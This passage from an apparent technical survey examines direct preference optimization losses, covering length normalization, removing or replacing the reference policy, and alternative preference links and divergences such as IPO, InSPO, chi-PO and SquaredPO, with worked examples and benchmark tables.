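They also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. After DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10. A token at −10 lowers the average by 0.1 in a response of 100 tokens and by 0.01 in one of 1,000. Averaging makes a single token matter less in a long response, which limits the effect of outliers. This dilution could be a drawback in a long proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the answer.

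### Should a loss ignore length?

Averaging removes the automatic advantage or disadvantage of having more tokens with the same log-ratio, but the policy can still learn a length preference from the labels. For any reward, including one that favours long responses and nothing else, there is a policy whose averaged log-ratios reproduce it. In the two-response example, the probability of the longer response rose from 0.5 to 0.79 when it had the higher reward.

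Truncation comes closer to ignoring length altogether. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one, because early tokens matter most during generation, and reports gains of up to 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO and SimPO. But suppose a 300-token answer repeats a 100-token answer word for word and then adds a necessary warning, and the rater prefers it because of the warning. After truncation, the two texts are the same except perhaps for the shorter one's end marker, so the model can learn at most that it should continue, and nothing about the warning. An α above zero in LD-DPO would keep part of this information.

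*BA-DPO* (2026) examines the problem on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset in which the longer answer is sometimes better. DPO made a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer than the reference policy's, and an 8-billion-parameter model's 68 tokens longer. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of this increase but overcorrected, so the model came to prefer the shorter response in held-out pairs of different lengths. SamPO's increases were 38% and 7% larger than DPO's, whereas Lu and colleagues had found shorter answers with SamPO. In an earlier test with repeated rounds of DPO, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that R-DPO and a simple length penalty shortened answers only to a limited extent.

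*BA-DPO* learns the strength of the length bias during training. Its estimates were between 0.69 and 0.81, whereas counting every win of the longer response as bias gave 0.99. This suggests that some longer answers may have won because they were better. The judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models rose with length, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 6.7 for SamPO, so *BA-DPO*'s score of 6.1, compared with 6.5 for DPO, could reflect lower quality or only fewer tokens.

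## Removing or replacing the reference policy

DPO compares the trained model with a fixed reference policy, whether it sums the log-ratios or averages them. To see what the comparison contributes, let G be the trained model's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let G_ref be the same gap under the reference policy. The DPO loss for a pair is then

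−log σ(β(G − G_ref))

The reference policy enters the DPO loss as one fixed number per pair, the gap between the two responses' values of β log π_ref(y|x). Unlike a prompt-level shift, it doesn't usually cancel, because these values usually differ. Two reference policies give the same loss if they have the same gap on every pair. For example, reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 for the two responses give the same loss as 0.04 and 0.02, but not the same loss as 0.3 and 0.3.

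The offset carries over to the best policy, in which π_ref multiplies exp(r/β). If a share q of raters prefers the chosen response, perfect optimization of either DPO or RLHF gives a gap of

G* = G_ref + (1/β) · log(q/(1 − q))

as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows. If the raters are evenly split, the best gap is the one the reference policy already had.

### A gradient that fades while the ranking is wrong

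Suppose the reference policy's log-probability is 60 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the model's gap to 10 nats. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 60) = 5. The weight on the pair, σ(−5), is about 0.007, which is 75 times smaller than the 0.5 at the start of training, even though the model still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. The loss on the pair is also about 0.007, and it has to fall to 0.0025 before the ranking reverses.

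Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this *premature satisfaction* in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The weight depends on how far the gap has moved, not on whether the ranking is right. A pair that the reference policy ranks correctly by 60 nats also starts with a weight of 0.5, and its weight falls to 0.007 only when the gap reaches 110 nats.

Whether the gradient fades too early depends on how strongly raters agree. If 10 out of 11 prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, the optimal gap is the reference gap of −60 plus 23, or −37, so a model with a gap of −10 has already overshot it. At this β, the optimum ranks the pair correctly only if more than 99.75% of raters prefer the chosen response, whereas at β = 0.01, 65% is enough.

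Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same condition in terms of rewards. The optimum ranks a pair correctly only if G_ref is above −(r⁺ − r⁻)/β, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The substitution that leads to DPO is valid for any G_ref, and DPO and RLHF have the same optimal gap, G_ref + (r⁺ − r⁻)/β. The paper's conclusion that the two methods optimize different objectives when the condition fails therefore doesn't follow. In that case, their shared optimum keeps the reference policy's wrong ranking.

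### How often DPO reverses a ranking

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured it for four open models after preference training, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama 2 7B Chat. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of validation pairs from AlpacaFarm correctly. The formula for G* gives Zephyr an accuracy between 90% and 100% under perfect optimization, depending on β. This estimate treats a preference as almost certain when all raters agreed, so it may be too high where only a few people voted.

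The same paper followed Pythia-2.8B through DPO training on HH-RLHF. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. The training loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

Length accounts for part of the low accuracy. If each token has a log-probability of −1, 60 extra tokens in the chosen response are enough to produce a gap of −60. In the paper, averaging log-probabilities over tokens raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%. The pairs that were hardest to reverse were also much longer than the easy ones.

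A later experiment shows that DPO can reverse many more rankings if β is small enough. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β:

| β | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by probability | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
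| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

*Accuracy on validation pairs*

In the worked example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the weight at a gap of −10 from 0.007 to 0.38, so the model keeps learning from the pair. But quality peaked before ranking accuracy did. At β = 0.005, Tulu-2-7B ranked 68% of pairs correctly but produced degenerate text. Small values of β also drastically lowered the probability of a few tokens. The probability of the token that marks the end of a response fell the most on average, and answers generally became longer.

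The two accuracy columns differ because DPO's loss measures only the first. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) call it *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the model than under the reference policy. They show that this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is the average loss minus the lowest that any predictor could reach. With an excess loss of 0.005, the accuracy is therefore within 10 percentage points of its maximum. The bound doesn't apply to the ranking by probability, and they caution that even contextual accuracy doesn't establish that the model writes better responses.

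Higher ranking accuracy doesn't establish this either. During one epoch of DPO on Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate at first rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still declining. A model can learn to distinguish the two responses in a pair and still write poor text.

### Leaving the reference out

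Setting G_ref to zero stops the gradient from fading on wrongly ranked pairs. The loss becomes −log σ(βG), which no longer depends on the choice of reference. This is the same as DPO with a uniform reference policy, which gives every response the same probability. In the worked example, the weight at a gap of −10 rises from 0.007 to 0.73.

The best policy also loses its factor of π_ref and becomes proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose a prompt has two sensible responses, each with a reference probability of about one half, and one garbled response with a reference probability of one in a million. The sensible responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the garbled response has a reward of 0, and β is 1. With the reference policy, the best policy gives the garbled response a probability of about one in two million. With a uniform reference, the garbled response gets 21%, the same as the sensible response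 with reward 0.

Training doesn't reach that optimum immediately. It normally starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with either loss, so the model already assigns low probability to garbled text. Neither loss includes the garbled response unless someone has labelled it. Removing the reference policy removes the term that weakens the gradient on a pair as its gap moves away from the reference policy's gap.

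Without the reference term, the pairs also start with very different weights, as they did for SimPO when it didn't divide by length. Dividing by length avoids most of this difference, but SimPO still has no term that limits drift from the starting model.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which its inventors applied to machine translation, keeps the summed log-probabilities and adds the supervised term −λ log π(y⁺|x). This term anchors the model to the chosen responses in the dataset instead of to its own earlier behaviour. If those responses are worse than what a strong model already writes, the term can pull the model towards weaker text.

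ORPO replaces log-probabilities with log-odds and also adds a supervised term:

−log π(y⁺|x) − λ log σ(o⁺ − o⁻), where o = log(p/(1 − p))

As in ASFT, p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The odds term stays the same if both responses' odds are multiplied by the same factor, but it changes if both values of p are multiplied by the same factor. With p at 0.5 and 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and −log σ(o⁺ − o⁻) is 0.51. Halving both values of p raises the loss to 0.56. The term therefore slightly penalizes lowering both values by the same factor, but the effect fades when both are small, because odds and probabilities are then nearly equal.

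ORPO's supervised term turned out to be costly when Gorbatovski and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. They reported these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO from the base model, with both terms | 14.8 |
| Supervised stage, then ORPO with both terms | 13.4 |
| Supervised stage, then the odds term alone | 24.1 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 23.4 |

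Fine-tuning first and then dropping the supervised term gave the best result, but it leaves nothing in the loss to keep the model near a fixed policy. β then no longer limits how far the model moves. In DPO, a very large β keeps the model at the reference policy, because even a small departure saturates the loss. With log-odds, a wrongly ranked pair keeps nearly its full weight until the ranking reverses, however large β is. Consistent with this, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that models trained on log-odds don't return to a KL divergence near zero at high β.

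### Using a different reference

Other methods keep an offset but change its value. The table uses the earlier pair with G_ref = −60, when the trained model's gap is −10 and β is 0.1.

| Method | Offset | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −60 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Reference term at half strength | −30 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Reference updated to the current model | −10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Uniform reference, or negative offsets clipped to zero | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |
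| Stronger reference with a gap of +10 | +10 | −2 | 0.88 |

**A stronger reference.** If a better model ranks the pair correctly, its offset sets a higher target for the model in training. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* tried two such models, which scored 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2 themselves:

| Model in training | Before | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
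|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

*Best score over several values of β*

Each model did best with a reference from its own family, which for Tulu-2-7B is Llama 2. With a reference from another family, Tulu-2-7B ended below its starting score. The paper suggests that a model and its reference must be similar enough, but it gives no measure of similarity for choosing a good reference in advance. With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model's starting checkpoint was the reference. The loss still limits how far the model's log-probability gaps drift, but from the stronger model's gaps instead of the starting checkpoint's.

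Better references rank fewer pairs wrongly, but still get many wrong. Yuan and colleagues computed the probability gaps between chosen and rejected responses for three Llama-3-8B models on UltraFeedback. Even the best model, which had already been trained with SimPO, gave the rejected response more probability in about 45% of pairs.

TR-DPO updates the reference policy during training. If the current model replaces the reference, the margin returns to zero and the weight to 0.5. The loss then depends only on changes since that update. In the example, the next 50 nats of progress would take the gap from −10 to +40. If each stage reaches its optimum for the same reward r, it multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), up to normalization. After k stages from an initial reference π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(kr/β), which a single stage would reach with β/k. Frequent updates can therefore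 undo the restraint that β appears to set.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, TR-DPO beat DPO in all four setups on AlpacaEval 2, by between 1.4 and 7.5 points. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also found that updating the reference in stages helped a model that handles images and text. Ordinary DPO converged slowly when the preference data had been gathered for a different family of models. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, and using the result as the reference, avoided this problem.

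HyPO, proposed by Yuan and colleagues, clips G_ref at zero, replacing it with max(0, G_ref). It matches DPO on pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly and ignores the reference on the others. After training from the same checkpoint with the same settings, DPO ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly and HyPO ranked 60.4% correctly. HyPO's answers also won 55.9% of direct comparisons.

HyPO's main result, an average relative gain of 41.2% over DPO, comes from combining clipping with a stronger reference and an added target margin. On Llama-3-8B, the full method raised the average AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.9 points, and clipping alone accounts for 4.7 of them. *FocalPO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach by concentrating training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It also beat DPO in all four setups in the same comparison, which makes it harder to attribute HyPO's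 gains to the corrected rankings.

Clipping also changes how the loss handles noisy labels. Suppose the reference policy gives A a log-probability 60 nats above B's, and raters are evenly split. DPO's loss is still lowest at a gap of 60. HyPO subtracts 60 when the label favours A and nothing when it favours B, so its loss is lowest at a gap of 30. HyPO therefore halves the reference policy's gap even though the labels contain no evidence against that policy. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, which is that HyPO pushes harder towards the error than DPO does when a label is wrong and the reference policy is right.

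Yang and colleagues require the policy to rank each chosen response above the rejected one by a minimum gap, and their method E-CPOC enforces this with a smooth margin. Its loss is exactly the smoothed version of HyPO, with the minimum gap as the clipping threshold. Their main experiments test another method, Constrained Preference Optimization, which shares the abbreviation CPO with a different method. It adds a margin proportional to 1/π_ref(y⁺|x) + 1/π_ref(y⁻|x). As written, this sum is about 10⁴³ for 100-token responses with a log-probability of −1 per token, and it varies enormously with length. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the method scored 26.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1 for DPO and 25.9 for SimPO.

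**Two coefficients.** Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, gives the reference term its own coefficient:

−log σ(βG − β_ref·G_ref)

Setting β_ref = β gives DPO, and setting β_ref = 0 removes the reference. Cho argues that two reference policies can rank all responses identically and still have log-probability gaps of very different sizes. If one policy is proportional to the square of the other, its gaps are twice as large, and so is DPO's offset. Halving β_ref restores the original loss exactly. The loss isn't invariant to how sharp the reference policy is, but adjusting β_ref can correct for this without changing β.

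The best policy becomes proportional to π_ref^(β_ref/β) · exp(r/β). This policy also maximizes the average reward minus β_ref times the KL divergence from the reference, plus (β − β_ref) times the policy's entropy. Lowering β_ref therefore weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference and strengthens a general preference for variety. When β_ref/β is one half, a garbled response with a reference probability of one in a million is weighted as if that probability were one in a thousand, before normalization.

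Cho also warns that a large β_ref stops the model from learning on pairs the reference policy ranks wrongly. Ordinary DPO starts with a loss of log 2, so Cho is wrong to add that it starts with a loss close to zero and therefore learns very little.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested nine ratios of β_ref to β between 0 and 2 on Pythia-2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the reference term was strong. When it was weak, the weights changed more, and higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate.

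### Does quality suffer without a reference?

The cleanest comparisons change the reference and leave the rest of the loss alone. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* did this with Mistral-7B and tuned β for each version:

| Reference | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Tokens per answer | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
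| None | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Starting model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

Training without a reference ranked more pairs correctly, but the answers were twice as long and scored lower. The model may have avoided collapse because the best β was 100. At that value a gap of only 0.1 gives a margin of 10, so a pair stops contributing almost as soon as it is ranked correctly. The third version scores a response by how much the prompt raises its probability, which removes the advantage of text that is common in any context, but it didn't match DPO either.

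Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of β. ORPO's published score in a comparable setting is 14.7, higher than the 13.4 of the original Zephyr model, which was trained by DPO with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, DPO scores 16.25, higher than ORPO.

Agarwal and colleagues varied the reference and the loss function together in their summarization experiment. They report that dropping the reference caused a small but consistent loss of quality, but their detailed results show this clearly only for the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the versions with and without a reference did about equally well against the starting model. In direct comparisons, the judge slightly preferred the version without a reference early in training. The version with a reference won after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed. The reference therefore didn't prevent the collapse, although a limit on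 drift might have been expected to. The margins also grew about as large with the reference as without it.

Comparisons between complete methods don't consistently favor either keeping or removing the reference policy. In all four of Yuan and colleagues' setups, SimPO scored above DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and contrastive CPO scored below DPO. Neither SimPO nor CPO uses a reference, so the difference between them must come from the averaging, the target margin or the supervised term. Yuan and colleagues searched only two values of β and two learning rates per method. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned more widely, DPO and SimPO performed similarly.

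A reference seems to help more when the starting model has had little fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 dialogues before preference training. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses, including SimPO and ORPO. At around 10%, every loss had reached at least 95% of its full-data score. The runs reused settings from the main experiments, so some losses might have done better with settings tuned for the small datasets.

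### What the reference knows

The strongest reason to keep the offset is that preference pairs contain very little information compared with pretraining. Both answers in a pair are usually grammatical, in the right language and relevant to the question, so a label for which one is better doesn't record those qualities. The reference policy has learned such things from far more text. The formula for G* adds the raters' log-odds, scaled by 1/β, to the reference policy's existing gap, much as Bayes' rule combines evidence with a prior. With one noisy label per pair, it makes sense to give that existing gap some weight.

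The reference policy's probabilities measure how likely a text is, not how good it is. A gap of 60 nats may reflect 60 extra tokens, an unusual style or a mistake, and DPO's offset is the same in each case. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore selects training pairs using the gap per token and scores length differences separately. It treats the size and sign of the per-token gap as an indicator of how much training on a pair risks making the model forget other abilities. The reference policy then helps decide which pairs to train on, as well as how strongly to train on them.

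## Changing the function between reward, preference and policy

DPO depends on two choices of function besides its reference policy. The logistic link turns a difference in reward into a preference probability, and the KL penalty determines how a reward becomes a policy. Replacing either can change which policy is optimal, even if the raters' choices stay the same.

### Why a ranking is not enough

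A monotone change of reward, such as cubing, keeps all responses in the same order. Only the order would matter if a policy could always give the best response, but the KL penalty makes a policy spread its probability over several responses, so the average reward matters too. Suppose one policy always gives a response with reward 2, while another gives responses with rewards of 3 and 0 equally often. The first has the higher average reward, 2 against 1.5, but cubing the rewards changes the averages to 8 and 13.5, so the second then has the higher average.

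Azar and colleagues make this choice explicit in a general objective:

maximize: average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy π generates the response y, a fixed policy generates the opponent y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Setting Ψ(q) = q gives IPO. Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds, gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds. In general, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(g(y)/β), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(q) over the opponents y′.

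The table shows two responses that each face two opponents.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the first opponent | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability of beating the second opponent | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Average probability, opponents equally likely | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Average log-odds, opponents equally likely | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Average log-odds, second opponent weighted 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities changes the favourite from B to A. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.1, A's share of their combined probability rises from 48% to 88%. This happens because log-odds rise steeply as a win becomes nearly certain. Going from 99% to about 99.3% adds as much as going from 50% to 60%. If the second opponent appears 80% of the time, both averages favour B.

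These reversals can't happen under Bradley–Terry, because a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent. The size of the gap between two responses can still change. With Ψ as the log-odds, each comparison contributes r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so the opponents shift every response to a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change the optimum. With IPO's Ψ, the gap depends on the opponents. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0. Against an opponent with reward 0, they win 73% and 50% of the time, a gap of 0.23. Against an opponent with reward −4, they win 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, a gap of 0.01. IPO's optimum therefore stays closer to the reference policy when the opponents are weak.

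### A policy that sees the rival response

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, regard any dependence on Ψ or the reference policy as a flaw. They prove the dependence with an example like the one above, in which one response wins 90% of the time against one opponent and 20% against another, while a second response wins 56% against both. Their version of the objective has no KL penalty, so the reference policy matters only because it supplies the opponents.

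The proposed remedy is to let the policy see the rival response before it answers. The best policy then picks whichever response is most likely to beat that rival. This choice is the same for every strictly increasing Ψ and doesn't depend on how often each rival appears. In the table, the policy would answer the first rival with A and the second with B, winning 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the best fixed response.

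This is the advantage of moving second in rock–paper–scissors, and it disappears if the rival is unknown. The theorem also states that seeing the rival brings no gain if Ψ of the preference probability is a difference between two scores, as the log-odds are under Bradley–Terry. Li and colleagues argue that people's preferences often violate this condition because the alternatives affect how people judge each option.

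The loss used in training differs from the theorem's objective:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x, y⁻)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x, y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

It comes from an objective with a KL penalty, which reintroduces both kinds of dependence. Suppose the rival is the second opponent in the table, the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, and β is 1. With a KL penalty added to the theorem's objective, the optimal policy favours B over A by 55% to 45% if Ψ is the probability and by 72% to 28% if Ψ is the log-odds. If the reference policy instead makes A ten times as likely as B, the optimal policy favours A in both cases. The optimal policy approaches the theorem's policy only as β approaches zero.

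The derivation of the loss also assumes that the log-odds of raters preferring y to y′ equal 2β log(π(y|x, y′)/π_ref(y|x)), which Li and colleagues call a mild assumption. Since both policies' probabilities sum to one, for a given y′ this log-ratio can't be positive for some responses y without being negative for others. Every y′ must therefore beat at least one response, unless it ties with all of them, so the assumption fails for any prompt that has a single worst response.

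InSPO's loss also constrains the policy less than DPO's does. If a prompt has only two responses, each with a reference probability of one half, DPO's best margin determines the whole policy for that prompt. In InSPO, the two log-ratios come from different distributions, one for each rival response. A policy that picks A 80% of the time when the rival is B, and B 20% of the time when the rival is A, therefore has the same loss as one with rates of 40% and 10%.

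Finally, the deployed model sees only the prompt, a situation that the loss never evaluates. Li and colleagues rely on the shared weights to carry over what the model learned with the rival in view. They tested this by adding the rival response to five existing losses:

| Loss | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
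| DPO | 26.8 → 29.9 | 16.3 → 23.9 | 40.3 → 40.3 | 32.6 → 35.3 |
| IPO | 20.3 → 28.8 | 16.2 → 18.5 | 35.6 → 37.7 | 30.5 → 32.8 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 → 29.1 | 16.1 → 19.0 | 41.1 → 41.0 | 33.1 → 35.0 |
| ORPO | 24.5 → 24.6 | 20.8 → 21.5 | 28.5 → 35.7 | 25.8 → 25.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1 → 32.7 | 21.0 → 24.4 | 44.5 → 44.5 | 33.8 → 35.9 |

*Win rates without and with the rival response in training; length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2*

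Most scores rose with InSPO, but Li and colleagues trained the InSPO models themselves and used publicly released checkpoints as baselines, so some of the gains may come from other differences in training. For Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO, the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 6.1 points while the length-controlled win rate stayed the same, which suggests that longer answers explain that gain.

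The results also provide a rough test of invariance, because DPO and IPO correspond to different choices of Ψ. If InSPO removed the dependence on Ψ, it should bring their scores closer together. On AlpacaEval 2, the gap between them shrank from 6.5 to 1.1 points for Mistral and from 4.7 to 2.6 for Llama. On Arena-Hard, it grew from 0.1 to 5.4 points for Mistral and from 2.1 to 2.5 for Llama. Li and colleagues also tried averaging the InSPO loss with the ordinary DPO loss, which trains the model on the prompt alone. This mixture beat InSPO on five of six measures, with a 3.8-point gain in Llama's length-controlled win rate. Conditioning on the rival response may help training, but these results don't show that invariance is the reason.

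### Another penalty, another score

The second function to vary is the one that turns rewards into a policy. Let t be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). An *f-divergence* measures how far a policy is from the reference by averaging a function f(t), where f(1) = 0, over the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence has f(t) = t log t.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r(x, y) − βf′(t) must be the same for every response. The reward is therefore βf′(t) plus a constant for the prompt, which cancels within a pair as β log Z(x) did. The loss becomes

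−log σ( βf′(t⁺) − βf′(t⁻) )

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced this family of losses. It found that reverse KL, DPO's usual divergence, typically gave the best alignment but less varied text than the alternatives.

| Loss | f(t) | f′(t), without constants | f is smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | log t | t = 0.37 |
| χPO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | t + log t | t = 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | (log t)/t | t = 1 |

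*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) derives χPO by adding a χ² penalty, ½(t − 1)², to the KL penalty. The KL penalty is still needed because it keeps every probability positive. The derivative of the χ² penalty stays finite as t falls to zero, so with that penalty alone the optimal policy can give a response zero probability, and the equation for the reward then fails.

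χPO's loss is not invariant when both labelled probabilities shrink by the same factor. In the earlier three-response example, the high policy had ratios of 2 and 0.2 for the chosen and rejected responses, and the low policy had ratios of 0.1 and 0.01. With β = 1, DPO's loss is 0.095 for both. χPO's margin is 4.10 for the high policy and 2.39 for the low one, so its losses are 0.016 and 0.087.

χPO loses most of this sensitivity when both probabilities are low, because t is then tiny compared with log t. Lowering the low policy's ratios another thousandfold raises χPO's loss only from 0.087 to 0.095. The ratio of the weights on the two gradients, d⁺/d⁻ = (1 + t⁺)/(1 + t⁻), likewise drops from 2.5 for the high policy to 1.09 for the low one. The log-probabilities of long responses can fall by tens of nats, and χPO then updates the pair almost as DPO does.

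The mixed penalty mainly limits how much a response's probability can rise. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 and a reward of 1, while every other response has a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets that response's probability rise to 18%. With the mixed penalty, it rises less than ninefold and stays below 0.01%. If the high reward is a mistake, it therefore badly distorts the policy under the KL penalty alone but hardly affects it under the mixed penalty.

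Huang and colleagues use a similar case to show how a wrong guess about unlabelled responses can cause displacement. The labels compare only an acceptable response with a poor one. The model can choose between just two reward functions, which fit these labels equally well but disagree about two responses that nobody has labelled. Suppose it picks the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the resulting policies are:

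| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Unlabelled, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unlabelled, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

DPO and χPO fit the same reward here and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. DPO lowers the probability of both labelled responses, while χPO raises the probability of the acceptable one. The average true reward is 0.30 under the reference policy, 0.03 after DPO and 0.36 after χPO.

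In the general theorem, the amount of data χPO needs to do nearly as well as another policy depends on how well the reference policy covers that policy. Coverage is measured by the average ratio of the other policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. In the example, this ratio is 2 for always giving the acceptable response and 20 for always giving the good unlabelled one. For DPO, the amount of data needed can depend on the worst-covered policy the model can represent. χPO's guarantee requires that the model can represent the optimum for the mixed penalty.

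### SquaredPO's two conditions

Pipano and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ask which functions f are suitable. Their first condition is that f′(t) must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero. If f is smooth enough and f′ has a limit at zero, the substitution works for every optimal policy exactly when this condition holds. They show that f need not be convex, although earlier work had assumed it was. Their second condition is the one described earlier, that f is smallest at t = 1 or above. Of the losses in the table of penalties, only SquaredPO meets it.

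SquaredPO can be read as DPO with a separate coefficient of β/t for each response. When a chosen response loses probability, its coefficient grows, and Pipano and colleagues expect this to counteract the drop. This works if the chosen response has fallen further than the rejected one. If the rejected response has fallen further, the margin becomes very large. With β = 1, the margin is 8.4 for the high policy and 437 for the low one, so shrinking both probabilities by the same factor lowers SquaredPO's loss.

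That large margin also stops training on the pair. Suppose β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, and the chosen response is at its reference probability while the rejected one's log-probability has fallen 5.8 nats below its reference value. SquaredPO's margin is then about 19, and the update is negligible. DPO's margin is 0.06, so its weight on the pair has hardly changed. SquaredPO seems to limit displacement mostly by ending the updates early.

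Giving up convexity causes a problem at higher ratios. The function (log t)/t rises only until the ratio t is about 2.7 and then falls, so ratios of 2 and 4 give the same score. Once the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 1 nat, which is very little for a whole paragraph, further increases no longer lower the loss. A policy can also satisfy the equation for the reward without being optimal, which Huang and colleagues prove can't happen for convex f.

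Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with all three losses, using settings that are standard for DPO. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

*Win rate against the starting model*

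Longer training made the model worse under DPO but not under SquaredPO, though SquaredPO never did much better than the starting model. A loss that stops early would produce this pattern. After one pass, the three models scored within half a point of each other on AlpacaEval 2.

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first pass of DPO, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. The corresponding figure for SquaredPO was 4.2%.

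### When a policy can stand in for a reward

Changing f changes the policy that training aims for, but a loss can also fit the labels differently and keep the same target. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) constructs a family of such losses. If R = e⁻ᵐ, where m is DPO's margin, then DPO's loss is log(1 + R), and one alternative is R² − 2/R. If a rater prefers the chosen response in 10 out of 11 comparisons, both losses have their lowest average at R = 0.1, or a margin of log 10. In dialogue tests with Pythia-2.8B, losses from this family improved on DPO in both win rate and variety, whereas changing the divergence traded one for the other.

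The losses lead to the same target only if the model has enough capacity to reach it. They weight pairs differently, so when a model can't fit every pair, which pairs it fits best depends on the loss.

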